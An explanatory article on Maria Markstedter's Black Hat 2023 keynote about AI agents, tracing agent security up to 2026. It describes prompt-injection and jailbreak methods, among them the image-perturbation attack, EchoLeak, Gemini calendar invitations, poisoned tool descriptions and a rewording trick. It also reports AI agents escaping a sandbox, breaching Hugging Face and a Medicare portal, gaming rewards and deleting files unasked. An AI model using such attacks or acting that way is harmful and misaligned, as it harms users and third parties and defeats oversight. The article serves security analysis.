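# Maria Markstedter's Black Hat USA 2023 keynote on AI and security

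## The speaker, the conference and the state of AI in August 2023

The security researcher Maria Markstedter gave the opening keynote of Black Hat USA 2023, a computer security conference in Las Vegas, on the morning of 9 August 2023. Her talk was titled "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow". She argued that businesses would give AI systems that act on their own access to their data and applications, and that systems able to take in images and sound would give attackers new ways in. She also argued that security researchers had to learn how the technology works because some of the problems it posed were still unsolved.

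### Maria Markstedter

Markstedter specializes in the security of software that runs on Arm processors, the family of chips inside nearly all mobile phones and a growing number of laptops. She founded her company, Azeria Labs, in 2017 because, by its own account, Arm devices were about to become dominant and nobody was looking very closely at how to secure them. The company trains engineers at technology firms, law enforcement agencies and conferences. It also offers free tutorials on a separate site without advertising. The tutorials start with assembly language, the human-readable form of the instructions a processor executes, and the company presents them as preparation for a further series on writing exploits.

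She teaches reverse engineering and exploitation. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system functions without its design or source code, for example by copying out the program stored in a home router and reading its machine instructions to learn how it checks a password. Exploitation means using a flaw found that way to make the program do something its makers never intended. Both deal with binaries, which are programs in the form the processor runs.

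Before the keynote she had also been chief product officer of Corellium, a startup that makes virtual copies of phones so that testers can examine them on an ordinary computer. In Black Hat's *Virtual ARM devices can Enable Security Testing, Vulnerability Research* (2023), Corellium's marketing chief explained the demand by saying that developers for conventional PC chips had had such virtual machines for decades, but people testing phones, cameras and cars had not. Apple sued over the product for copyright infringement, according to BM.GE's *Forbes Cybersecurity Awards 2020* (2020). That article is a repost of Forbes magazine's awards, which also named Markstedter person of the year in cybersecurity.

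*Blue Fox* (Markstedter, 2023), a 480-page book, came out a few months before the talk. Its first part covers Arm's instruction sets and its second covers reverse engineering. The last chapter analyzes malware written for Apple's Arm-based Macs. None of the twelve chapters deals with machine learning, and according to her company biography, Markstedter's research focuses on Arm reverse engineering and binary exploitation.

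Markstedter came to AI from outside the field. Her forecasts draw on her knowledge of how attackers take new devices apart, and they carry less weight on how models work or how fast they would improve. Her main comparison also came from her own field. She told the audience that the first iPhone ran every program as root, meaning with full control of the device, and that businesses adopted it anyway. SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote* quotes the passage at length.

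### Black Hat and its audience

Jeff Moss founded both Black Hat and DEF CON, the hacker convention held in Las Vegas around the same time. *Black Hat 2025 & DEF CON 33* (Dunn, 2025) describes Black Hat as the formal, professional event and DEF CON as the community-driven one. Tanium's *5 Must-See Sessions at Black Hat 2023* (2023) lists hackers, entrepreneurs, government officials and chief information security officers (the executives responsible for a company's security) among Black Hat's visitors.

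The 2023 conference began with four days of courses, followed by two days of "briefings", research talks selected by a review board that includes Markstedter. Black Hat (2023) counted 22,750 attendees, 19,750 of them on site, and reported visitors from 127 countries, 98 briefings and more than 440 exhibiting companies. Attendance was a record at the time and has stayed at about that level. Black Hat (2025) reported 20,000 people attending in person two years later.

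Most of these people knew how to defend networks and break software, but far fewer knew how to examine a machine learning system. The chipmaker NVIDIA taught a two-day course on the subject at the conference, and its trainers wrote that many security teams had to evaluate AI products without the skills to do it properly.

Markstedter gave the first of three keynotes, at nine o'clock on the first morning of briefings. That afternoon Jen Easterly, director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, talked with Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, about what Ukraine's defenders had learned from the war. The next morning Kemba Walden, the acting US national cyber director, spoke about the White House's cybersecurity strategy. Judging by the titles that Black Hat (2023) published in July, only Markstedter's keynote was about AI, although DARPA, the US military's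 research agency, also announced an AI security contest during the opening session.

### Jeff Moss's introduction

Moss spoke first and described AI in economic terms. He said that AI is essentially prediction and that prediction keeps getting cheaper, so companies will have an incentive to turn other kinds of problems into prediction problems. Security analysts search logs of computer activity for signs of an attack. Dark Reading's *Black Hat Opens With Call to Steer AI From Predictions to Policy* (2023) reports that Moss expected "prediction analysis" to replace this search, with a model trained on past activity estimating what current activity is likely to mean. He compared this to cars that predict when to brake from models of how people have driven.

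The scheme needs somebody to measure how accurate the predictions are and publish the result, a condition that Joseph Carson, chief security scientist at the access-management company Delinea, supplied in his write-up for SC Media (2023). Otherwise, a security team cannot know how far to rely on the predictions, and checking them could easily take more of an analyst's time than they save.

Moss's other theme was regulation. He said governments had never really got ahead of a technology before but were trying to this time, which gave the audience a chance to help write the rules. They could help decide who should answer for an algorithm's decisions, or what a company may use as training data. There was little basis for his optimism in 2023. The US example in the coverage was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document that set out non-binding principles. The weakness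 of the rules doesn't undermine his advice, though, because outsiders have the most influence when rules are still in early draft.

Moss was angrier about data. The video-call company Zoom had just changed its terms of service so that it could train AI on some customer data, and he objected that users could not opt out. He asked whether a company has any right to scrape a photography site to train a product it sells. He suggested that as AI-made material spreads, authentic information will become scarce and therefore valuable, and that people might each keep a personal store of "uncorrupted" data to control or sell.

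### AI as the audience knew it

OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over eight months before the keynote. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which can answer questions and follow instructions. Given the words "Payment is due within thirty", such a model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one (probably "days"), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

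The models usually pick with some randomness, which makes them nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different actions or outputs. A model asked twice to summarize the same contract may leave out a clause the second time that it included the first time. This matters more to security testers than to casual users, because testers are used to repeating an input and seeing the same fault again.

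According to Crouse (2023), in *Black Hat 2023 Keynote*, Markstedter told the audience that many companies had first responded to ChatGPT by banning staff from using it, for fear of leaking sensitive data to an outside provider. By default, she explained, whatever a user typed in became part of OpenAI's data. She nevertheless concluded that businesses were adopting AI, because they were also buying access to models through services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, which let them build the technology into their own products while keeping more control of their data.

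The AI models most people had used by August 2023 took in text and returned text. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a fuse box and ask in writing which switch has tripped. Few multimodal products had reached the public. Markstedter said the idea had been around for two years and was starting to take off that year.

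AI agents were at an even earlier stage. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and data that carries out a task in several steps, choosing the steps itself. If a company tells an agent to pay the month's invoices, the model writes a request to open the mailbox, ordinary software carries out the request, and the contents of the mailbox come back to the model as text. The model reads a bill, looks up the matching order, compares the two, and schedules a payment. Markstedter called the agents of the day experimental and said people were "fumbling around" with them. Her example was ACT-1, a model that the startup Adept was developing to operate a web browser and other software as a person would.

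The invoice agent also helps explain the talk's security vocabulary. Its attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out, which here means the mailbox, the attachments, the order database and the payment system. Anyone who knows the email address can reach the mailbox.

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. For this bill-paying agent, it might list the company's bank balance, a fraudster posing as a supplier, and a forged bill. Before the company used the agent, the forged bill had to fool a clerk. Now the threat model must also include indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, a web page or an image. The fraudster could add white text to the bill's white background, telling the agent to pay a different account. A clerk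 wouldn't see this text, but the model receives it through the same channel as the company's instructions and may obey it.

Two more terms concern limits on what an agent can do once somebody has fooled it. Identity and access management covers the systems that establish who or what is making a request and decide what it may see and do. These systems let a clerk who logs in open the purchase records but not the payroll. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, so the invoice agent might prepare payments while a person approves them. In his write-up of the keynote, Carson treats an AI agent as one more identity to manage and asks whether least privilege should apply to it. That question is harder for a nondeterministic agent than for a clerk, because nobody can list in advance every step the task will require.

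### What record of the talk survives

The best record of the keynote is the one-hour video on Black Hat's YouTube channel, listed in Class Central's *Guardians of the AI Era*. At first, only conference pass holders could watch the sessions online, from 16 August to 18 September 2023. Public release usually comes much later, and Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* reports a seven-month delay for a later edition. Reporters who wrote in the week of the talk therefore relied on their own notes or recordings, and their quotations differ.

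Crouse's report for TechRepublic is the fullest. She worked from a transcript of a colleague's recording, but the report still has small errors. A caption dates the talk to 10 August and misspells the name of Markstedter's company. In one quotation, Markstedter warns that "data infiltration" will become trivial because agents can reach all of a company's data, but the context requires "exfiltration", the usual word for getting data out.

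Three sources give different wordings of the sentence in which she summed up what businesses had to rethink. Crouse has "identity and asset management" of "autonomous systems". SC Media also has "autonomous systems", but with "identity access management". Gately (2023), in *Black Hat USA*, has "identity access management" too, but with "autonomous assistants". The word "asset" changes the meaning, since asset management means keeping track of the equipment and software a company owns. It is probably a mishearing in the transcript, because Carson also understood her to mean identity and access management.

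BizTech admits in an editor's note at the top of *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) that an earlier version misquoted Markstedter. The corrected article gives $28.5 billion by 2028 as a forecast for the whole AI market, but the title of the source it cites limits the figure to autonomous AI and agents.

Gately's outlet, Channel Futures, had the same parent company as Black Hat, and a security vendor paid the travel costs of the TechRepublic reporter who made the recording. These ties may have made the reports friendlier, but they give no reason to suspect the quotations. The reporters agree closely on Markstedter's main points, and only the exact wording of a phrase is in doubt until someone checks it against the video.

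The advance publicity is a poor guide to what she said because it did not mention autonomous agents. She thought the technology was heading towards them, and they were the source of her most serious worries. Black Hat (2023) promised a talk on the challenges AI brings to the security industry and on how professionals could use it to their advantage. The preview by ReversingLabs (2023), a security company, added a history of AI and some advice on deploying AI tools. She did give the history, which McClary (2023), in *Black Hat USA day 1*, recalls as tracing the public's use of AI from the search engines of the 1990s to ChatGPT.

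## The argument about autonomous agents, and what agents did by 2026

Markstedter based her argument about agents mostly on how technology companies behave, rather than on how the models work. Companies race to dominate each new market, so they sell products before securing them, and customers buy them anyway. She expected the same to happen with AI, and she expected agents to be the product businesses wanted most. If so, companies would have to rethink how they decide who may see and do what.

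### The race and the first iPhone

In 2023 Microsoft was leading the AI race. It had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was rushing to add ChatGPT to all its products. Markstedter compared the models to a "troubled teenager" who lies, makes things up and can't be predicted, and she joked that the teenager was at least in the safe hands of companies competing for market share. Gately reports that this got a big laugh. She argued that securing a product delays it, and that a company that waits may lose the market.

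She cited the first iPhone as a precedent. It ran everything as root and had no sandboxing, a technique that confines each program to its own files and a short list of permitted actions. Without sandboxing, a bug in the web browser could give an attacker control of the whole phone. According to Crouse, Markstedter recalled how jailbreakers, people who broke Apple's restrictions on their own phones, kept the company busy closing security holes. *Postcards from Hacker Summer Camp 2023* (Brumfield, 2023) quotes her more general claim that companies didn't decide to invest in security on their own: "Hackers forced them to."

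That is a little too simple, because Apple also had a commercial reason to add sandboxing. It did so in July 2008, when it opened its App Store, and it could hardly have sold strangers' programs to millions of people if any of those programs could take over the phone. Markstedter partly granted this. BizTech quotes her saying that no vendor wants a reputation for being easy to hack, since it has revenue to protect. Her argument depends only on the claim that security arrives after the product is in use. That delay was tolerable in 2007, when few businesses kept anything important on an iPhone, but it would be less tolerable for an agent that has access to the payroll from its first day.

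### From banned chatbots to a workforce of agents

Businesses were renting AI models from cloud providers even as some companies banned ChatGPT. Markstedter called this renting machine learning as a service, and she acknowledged that the bans alone could suggest businesses were rejecting AI. Renting eased the worry behind the bans, but it also put the model next to the company's most valuable records. She told the audience to protect a model's data as carefully as any other sensitive data.

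Markstedter said businesses "really want" agents, a "super-smart workforce" that works at all hours and draws no salary. Her example was Adept's ACT-1, because the company's stated goal was a system that could do anything a person can do in front of a computer. A startup's ambition for an unfinished model was weak evidence of what businesses would buy. The appeal of labor without wages was the better reason to expect demand.

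She also anticipated the reply that agents would stay under human control. SC Media quotes her as answering that an agent's usefulness depends on its autonomy. If an employee has to check every step, the company may as well have the employee do the job. Companies will therefore let agents act, and because the models are nondeterministic, nobody will know in advance exactly what an agent will do with its authority over the company's data and applications. She concluded that identity and access management and data security needed rethinking. The argument's weak point is that it treats autonomy as nearly all or nothing.

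### An agent asked to fix a fault

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop starts rejecting some orders, and the shop tells an agent to find the fault and fix it. The agent first needs the error logs, which include customers' names and addresses. The logs point to the discount calculation, so it needs the source code. To reproduce the fault, it needs a few of the failed orders from the customer database, and it will probably search the web for the error message. It then needs permission to deploy the fix to the live site. Nobody could have listed all this access in advance, because each item depends on what the agent found in the step before.

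Most companies grant access by role. A developer can read the code and the logs, and a few senior developers can also change the live site. If the shop gives the agent a senior developer's role, the agent gets every permission any repair might need, including access to the entire customer database even when it needs only five orders. With less access, it may get stuck partway through a repair and have to wait until someone is available.

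The written rules also permit actions that an employer wouldn't want. A senior developer fixing errors in a discount feature could copy the customer database to a test machine, or remove the feature entirely. She does neither because she knows her employer would object. An agent told to stop the errors might do either, and the access system would record a permitted action by an authorized user.

The logs would be misleading too. If the agent worked under the developer's login, they would show her changing the live site at 9:40 on Friday evening. An investigator couldn't tell which actions were hers, or what the agent had read just before it acted, which might have included an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page.

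The shop can solve part of the problem with ordinary engineering by giving the agent its own identity, linking that identity to the person who assigned the task, and granting access to five orders for one hour. In his write-up for SC Media, Carson also wanted an agent to have only the minimum data it needs. Deciding what that minimum is for each request is harder. Markstedter said the problem reminded her of the previous ten years' work on securing outside software services that connect to company data. But such a service makes the same few kinds of request every day, so an unusual one stands out, whereas a repair agent may need to make an unusual request to do its job.

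### Can anyone patch a model?

The iPhone comparison suggests that agents will start out insecure and improve as people find the flaws. Ordinary software improves this way because a developer can find the code that causes a bug and fix it. If a program crashes on passwords longer than 64 characters, a developer corrects the faulty line, tests a long password again and sends the update to every customer.

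A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and none of them is an instruction to delete files when the model is confused. Developers can train the model against a bad habit, which usually makes the habit rarer in situations like those in training, but they can't be sure the same is true in other situations.

OpenAI's own repairs have reduced this problem without eliminating it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company found a model retained its instructions less reliably in long sessions, changed the training, and saw its behavior in long tests improve. OpenAI also replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved, and its new controls caught far more of the bad actions than before, but not all of them. Catching an action also doesn't remove the model's tendency to take it.

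Training can also make agents' behavior worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. A software patch can also introduce a bug, though a developer can normally trace it and undo the change.

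So the patching part of the comparison is weak, but the sandboxing part is stronger. Apple assumed that some programs on the phone would misbehave and limited what they could reach, so it never had to fix every one. The same approach suits an agent whose behavior nobody can fully correct, as long as the agent can't get around the limits.

### Limited access and human approval

Markstedter left her audience with a choice. They could show that "autonomous, all-access agents" were far too risky, or they could accept that such agents were coming and find ways to make them safe. The choice is less stark than it sounds, because a company can reject all-access agents and still use agents with less access. The online shop could have its agent work on a copy of the site filled with invented customers, and have a developer read the repair before it goes live. Finding the fault is usually most of the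 work, so the shop would keep most of the benefit. (One could call this a way of making agents safe, and then it falls under her second option. Either way, the agent no longer has access to everything.)

Official advice has moved in this direction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, warns that AI systems can open new attack paths through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without adequate safeguards, and calls human oversight essential. OpenAI has built a form of approval into its long-running sessions. When the monitoring software pauses a session, the user can review what happened and decide whether the model should continue.

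Events in July 2026 strengthened the case for approval. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent and with no attacker involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may not all be accurate, but an approval rule can prevent losses of this kind. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the rule, because a model that misreads its permissions may also misread an instruction to ask first.

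Somebody who has to approve forty requests in an evening will soon stop reading them. It is sensible to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or paying a new supplier, and let the agent get on with the rest. Markstedter was right that making agents more useful tends to mean giving them more autonomy, and the pressure to do so grows as agents improve and each approval starts to feel like a formality. Limited access is a workable third option for most office tasks, but companies will be under constant pressure to loosen the limits.

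### Adept and the spread of agents

Adept did not become the company that brought agents into offices. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team, and licensed its technology. Late that year Amazon set up a San Francisco laboratory under Luan to develop agents for businesses. He left in February 2026, and Amazon closed the laboratory in July, as the Hungarian site PCWPlus reported in *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*. Amazon said it was concentrating on the projects most valuable to customers and would keep developing large models. Wilkins (2026) is more critical of the cuts in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, and adds that the money is going to a new project under a prominent robotics researcher.

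The kind of product Markstedter had picked did reach the market, but from other companies. In October 2024, fourteen months after the keynote, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its model Claude look at a screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser, at first only for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

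Business use is harder to measure. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting. No more than 10% were scaling one up in any single function, such as IT or marketing. These figures are more than a year old, and "scaling up" is the respondents' own description. Use has very probably grown since. By July 2026, users around the world had let GPT-5.6 Sol change their files and databases and had been affected by its deletions. Markstedter's forecast of demand was correct, though the survey doesn't show how many firms had given an agent access to almost everything.

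### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 came from a developer's own tests and research. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off the usual safeguards to see the most they could do. The models escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, might have the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers.

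The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI shut down the research model, and the Alabama attorney general's office later subpoenaed the company.

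OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios took these details from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. After the breach, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". Markstedter had described this trade-off between speed and security. Much as she would have predicted, the company changed its mind about it only after a break-in, in this case by its own agents.

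The Medicare case is harder to discount than the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had told the models to hack. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), call this "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Businesses routinely give agents research tasks like this one, although this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

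The direct damage was small. The agent read some internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information. The slow response did more harm to OpenAI's standing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days later.

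Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable", Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. He ordered the review, which will consider what AI companies must report and whether existing penalties are adequate. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament. Kwon said the company would now report such incidents immediately and had a system for stepping in when it found that its agents could take unauthorized actions, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

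Markstedter's argument covers these incidents only in part. She said that agents would be unpredictable and that companies needed a threat model for their actions, but in the harms she described, an outsider usually deceived the agent. She compared the agent to a person who believes anything on the internet and does whatever the internet says. Nobody deceived OpenAI's agents, which met an obstacle while carrying out a task and found a way around it. An expert quoted by Scimex, a site that supplies scientists' comments to journalists, similarly says of Hugging Face that the danger developed over a sequence of actions towards the assigned goal, so testing single answers would have missed it. A threat model for an agent therefore has to list the agent itself among the possible attackers, even when everyone who gives it instructions is honest.

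Her remedy also fits only in part. Stricter access management might have kept the agents away from OpenAI's 956 secrets, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had given the agents no access to limit. Markstedter was advising businesses that chose to adopt agents, and neither organization had chosen to adopt these. They had to fix their own flaws, notice intruders, and rely on the agents' owner to watch what its agents did. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources can't see its agent probing somebody else's system as it happens, other organizations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

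### Identities for agents

The part of the argument about identity has held up well. Two years after the keynote, theCUBE Research (2025) reported from Black Hat that identity and access were central to many of its conversations there, and described a "rapidly multiplying army" of agents with "non-human identities". A non-human identity is any account that belongs to software instead of a person.

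In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. It proposed a project to try out existing identity standards on these agents. One candidate is OAuth, which lets someone give a calendar app access to their appointments without handing over their email password. NIST's questions to the public included how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need to take, and how to link an agent's identity to the person it acts for.

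Under such a standard, the online shop could give the repair agent a pass to read five orders until ten o'clock, issued in the name of the developer who assigned the task. The log would then show which actions were the agent's. A person or program would still have to decide on Friday evening that five orders were enough. The pass would restrain the agent only where systems check it, so the shop would also need to fix the flaws that let an agent in without one.

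## Hidden instructions in text, images and sound, from 2023 to 2026

Companies have spent years teaching staff not to open attachments in suspicious emails. Markstedter told the Black Hat audience that agents would undo much of that work, because an agent that handles email opens the attachments itself. Crouse quotes her concern about agents "being exploited by automatically processing malicious email attachments".

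More broadly, she claimed that every kind of material an agent reads is a channel for an attacker's instructions. An agent that reads emails, looks at photographs and listens to voicemail has three such channels. SC Media reports that she warned that the more sources an AI system draws on, the greater the risk that somebody corrupts one of them. She repeated the point at a software conference in February 2024. According to TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration*, she said there that attackers could hide instructions in images and audio files as well as in web pages and emails.

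### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives its input as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text turned into numbers. The company's standing instructions, the user's request and the email the agent just opened all go into the same series. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls it "one undifferentiated sequence".

A user might ask a model to summarize an email that says "Please send the quarterly figures to the address below." To summarize the email properly, the model has to recognize this sentence as a request. But it can then also carry out the request, and only its training inclines it to summarize the request instead.

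Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into the name field of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. Wagenseil (2025) reports in *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* that Rebecca Lynch of NVIDIA compared prompt injection to this older attack at Black Hat 2025. The same fix doesn't work for prompt injection, because a model has no separate channel for data.

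Developers can label outside text and train a model to respect the labels. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes models trained to read marked data blocks without following any instructions inside them. But a model only learns this separation through training, whereas the database's code enforces it every time.

### The July 2023 paper

Researchers had shown earlier in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could take over a chatbot. For images and sound, Markstedter relied on *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, a paper from the month before her keynote. In it, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered pictures and recordings so that a chatbot asked to describe them produced the attacker's words instead.

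The method starts with an ordinary picture and a sentence the attacker wants the chatbot to write. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of that sentence, nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, and repeats. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(M(q,\;x+\delta),\;y^{*}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ is the change to it (the "perturbation"), and $q$ is a guess at the user's question, such as "Can you describe this image?" $M$ gives the model's predicted answer, $y^{*}$ is the text the attacker wants, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. The same procedure works on a sound recording.

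The researchers tested two attacks on two freely available chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In the first, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound clip, and it answered with a phishing message. The second, "dialog poisoning", relies on the chatbot rereading the conversation before each new answer. A doctored picture made LLaVA say in its first answer that it would follow an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. LLaVA then followed that instruction in later answers, while still describing the picture correctly.

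The attacker needed "white-box" access, meaning a complete copy of the model, because the calculation uses the model's internal numbers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought this realistic, since companies publish some capable models and others might leak. They did not attack ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They reported a handful of examples and no success rates, and neither chatbot they tested had tools for acting on an instruction.

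The paper also did not show an invisible attack. Its method put no limit on how much a picture could change, but in several cases the alteration looked like a flaw in image processing. In dialog poisoning, the user could read the planted instruction in the chatbot's first answer. The paper is good evidence that pictures and sounds can steer a model, but much weaker evidence that an attacker in 2023 could use a harmless-looking photograph to steal from a business.

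Crouse's summary of the paper is garbled. It describes a "picture of an audio file" that puts malicious instructions into code an AI might later use. The researchers altered images and audio recordings separately, and the instructions went into the chatbot's conversation, not into code. Her summary also says the file looks and sounds harmless to people, but the researchers had left that for future work. They presented the attack at Black Hat Europe later that year, according to Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio* (2023).

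### EchoLeak

The best-known test of Markstedter's email warning came in 2025 and targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at the security company Aim got confidential data out of Copilot with a single email that had no doctored image or attachment.

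Anyone outside the company could send the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information it could access and put it in an image's web address. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker and showed the employee, at most, a broken picture.

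Microsoft had safeguards at several points. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into safe and suspicious, was supposed to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed this email because the text never mentioned AI and read like a request to a colleague. Other safeguards removed outside links and limited where images could load from, and the researchers found gaps in both.

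Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Researchers found the EchoLeak flaw, and Microsoft closed it, before any known theft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore goes too far in calling it the first known case of somebody "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of an attack that had already turned up in a dozen products. EchoLeak stood out because it affected a very widely used office product and needed no click, although the employee did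 have to ask Copilot a question. It also worked even though Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an assistant with much less autonomy than the agents Markstedter had in mind could already leak a company's files.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later demonstrated a much simpler attack. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in emails, shared documents and, most often, the titles of calendar invitations. When a user asked Google's assistant Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini read the attacker's title along with the others.

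The three researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts and presented them at Black Hat in 2025. Gemini deleted an appointment, switched on a boiler and opened the windows of an apartment. On an Android phone, it launched Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. In several cases nothing happened until the user thanked the assistant, which would make it hard for a victim to connect the action with an invitation.

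Nassi and colleagues wanted to disprove the belief that attacks on AI products require a copy of the model, expensive processors and expertise in machine learning. Their attack required a laptop and the victim's email address. The 2023 attack had required a copy of the model and much of that expertise.

They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical, using a scoring scheme they had adapted from car security. Nearly all the attacks received the same top score for likelihood, so the differences between ratings mostly reflect how bad each outcome would be. They also scored likelihood on the assumption that the invitation reaches the calendar, which depends on the user's settings.

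Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. Before the researchers published, it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

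### Did images and sound matter?

Most of the damage in the documented cases came from plain text. EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks both began with typed words, and EchoLeak used an image only to send out the stolen data. Even a tool's description can carry an attack. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which a tool that offered a random fact of the day later changed its own description. The new description instructed the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the real WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

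The likely reason is that written instructions still work and take less effort. Anybody can write a sentence and try another if it fails, whereas the pixel method of 2023 needs a copy of the target model and some computation for every picture.

Images have mattered more than sound. *Unbridled Icarus*, a 2024 survey of image attacks, lists a 2023 attack on Google's Bard. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack on systems that search a private collection before answering. The attacker puts an instruction inside an image to extract the collection's contents. The researchers treat the use of images as well established, and point out that companies' prompt injection filters check text but ignore the pixels of any accompanying image. As text filters improve, attackers will find this gap more attractive.

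Attackers can also put instructions in images as ordinary text, which is easier than doctoring pixels. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen receives the words on a web page as part of a picture, so an attacker only has to write on the page. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried putting written instructions into images in 2023. This failed with LLaVA and PandaGPT, but they expected it might work on models trained to read text in pictures, an ability that agents using a screen need. Markstedter was right about images as a channel, though the ordinary words in them may matter more than the doctored pixels she cited. For sound, the public evidence still consists mostly of laboratory demonstrations.

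Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools for hijacking agents. SmarterArticles cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and depend partly on how good the detector is.

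### Training models to refuse

Markstedter mentioned model alignment as a possible defense. In this context, it means teaching a model to avoid actions that conflict with its intended purpose. But she noted that some attacks are designed to persuade a model to act against its alignment.

At Black Hat 2025, a researcher from the security company Zenity showed that rewording a request could get around an AI's refusal. The programming assistant Cursor refused to search a project for secret keys. The researcher then defined an "apple" as any text that begins the way such keys do and asked Cursor to search for apples, and it found the keys. Zenity also got a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to email out customer records. Microsoft blocked the prompts Zenity had used, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told the audience that an attacker could phrase the same instructions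 differently.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in different words, so a developer who counts the examples can overestimate how many different attacks the model has seen.

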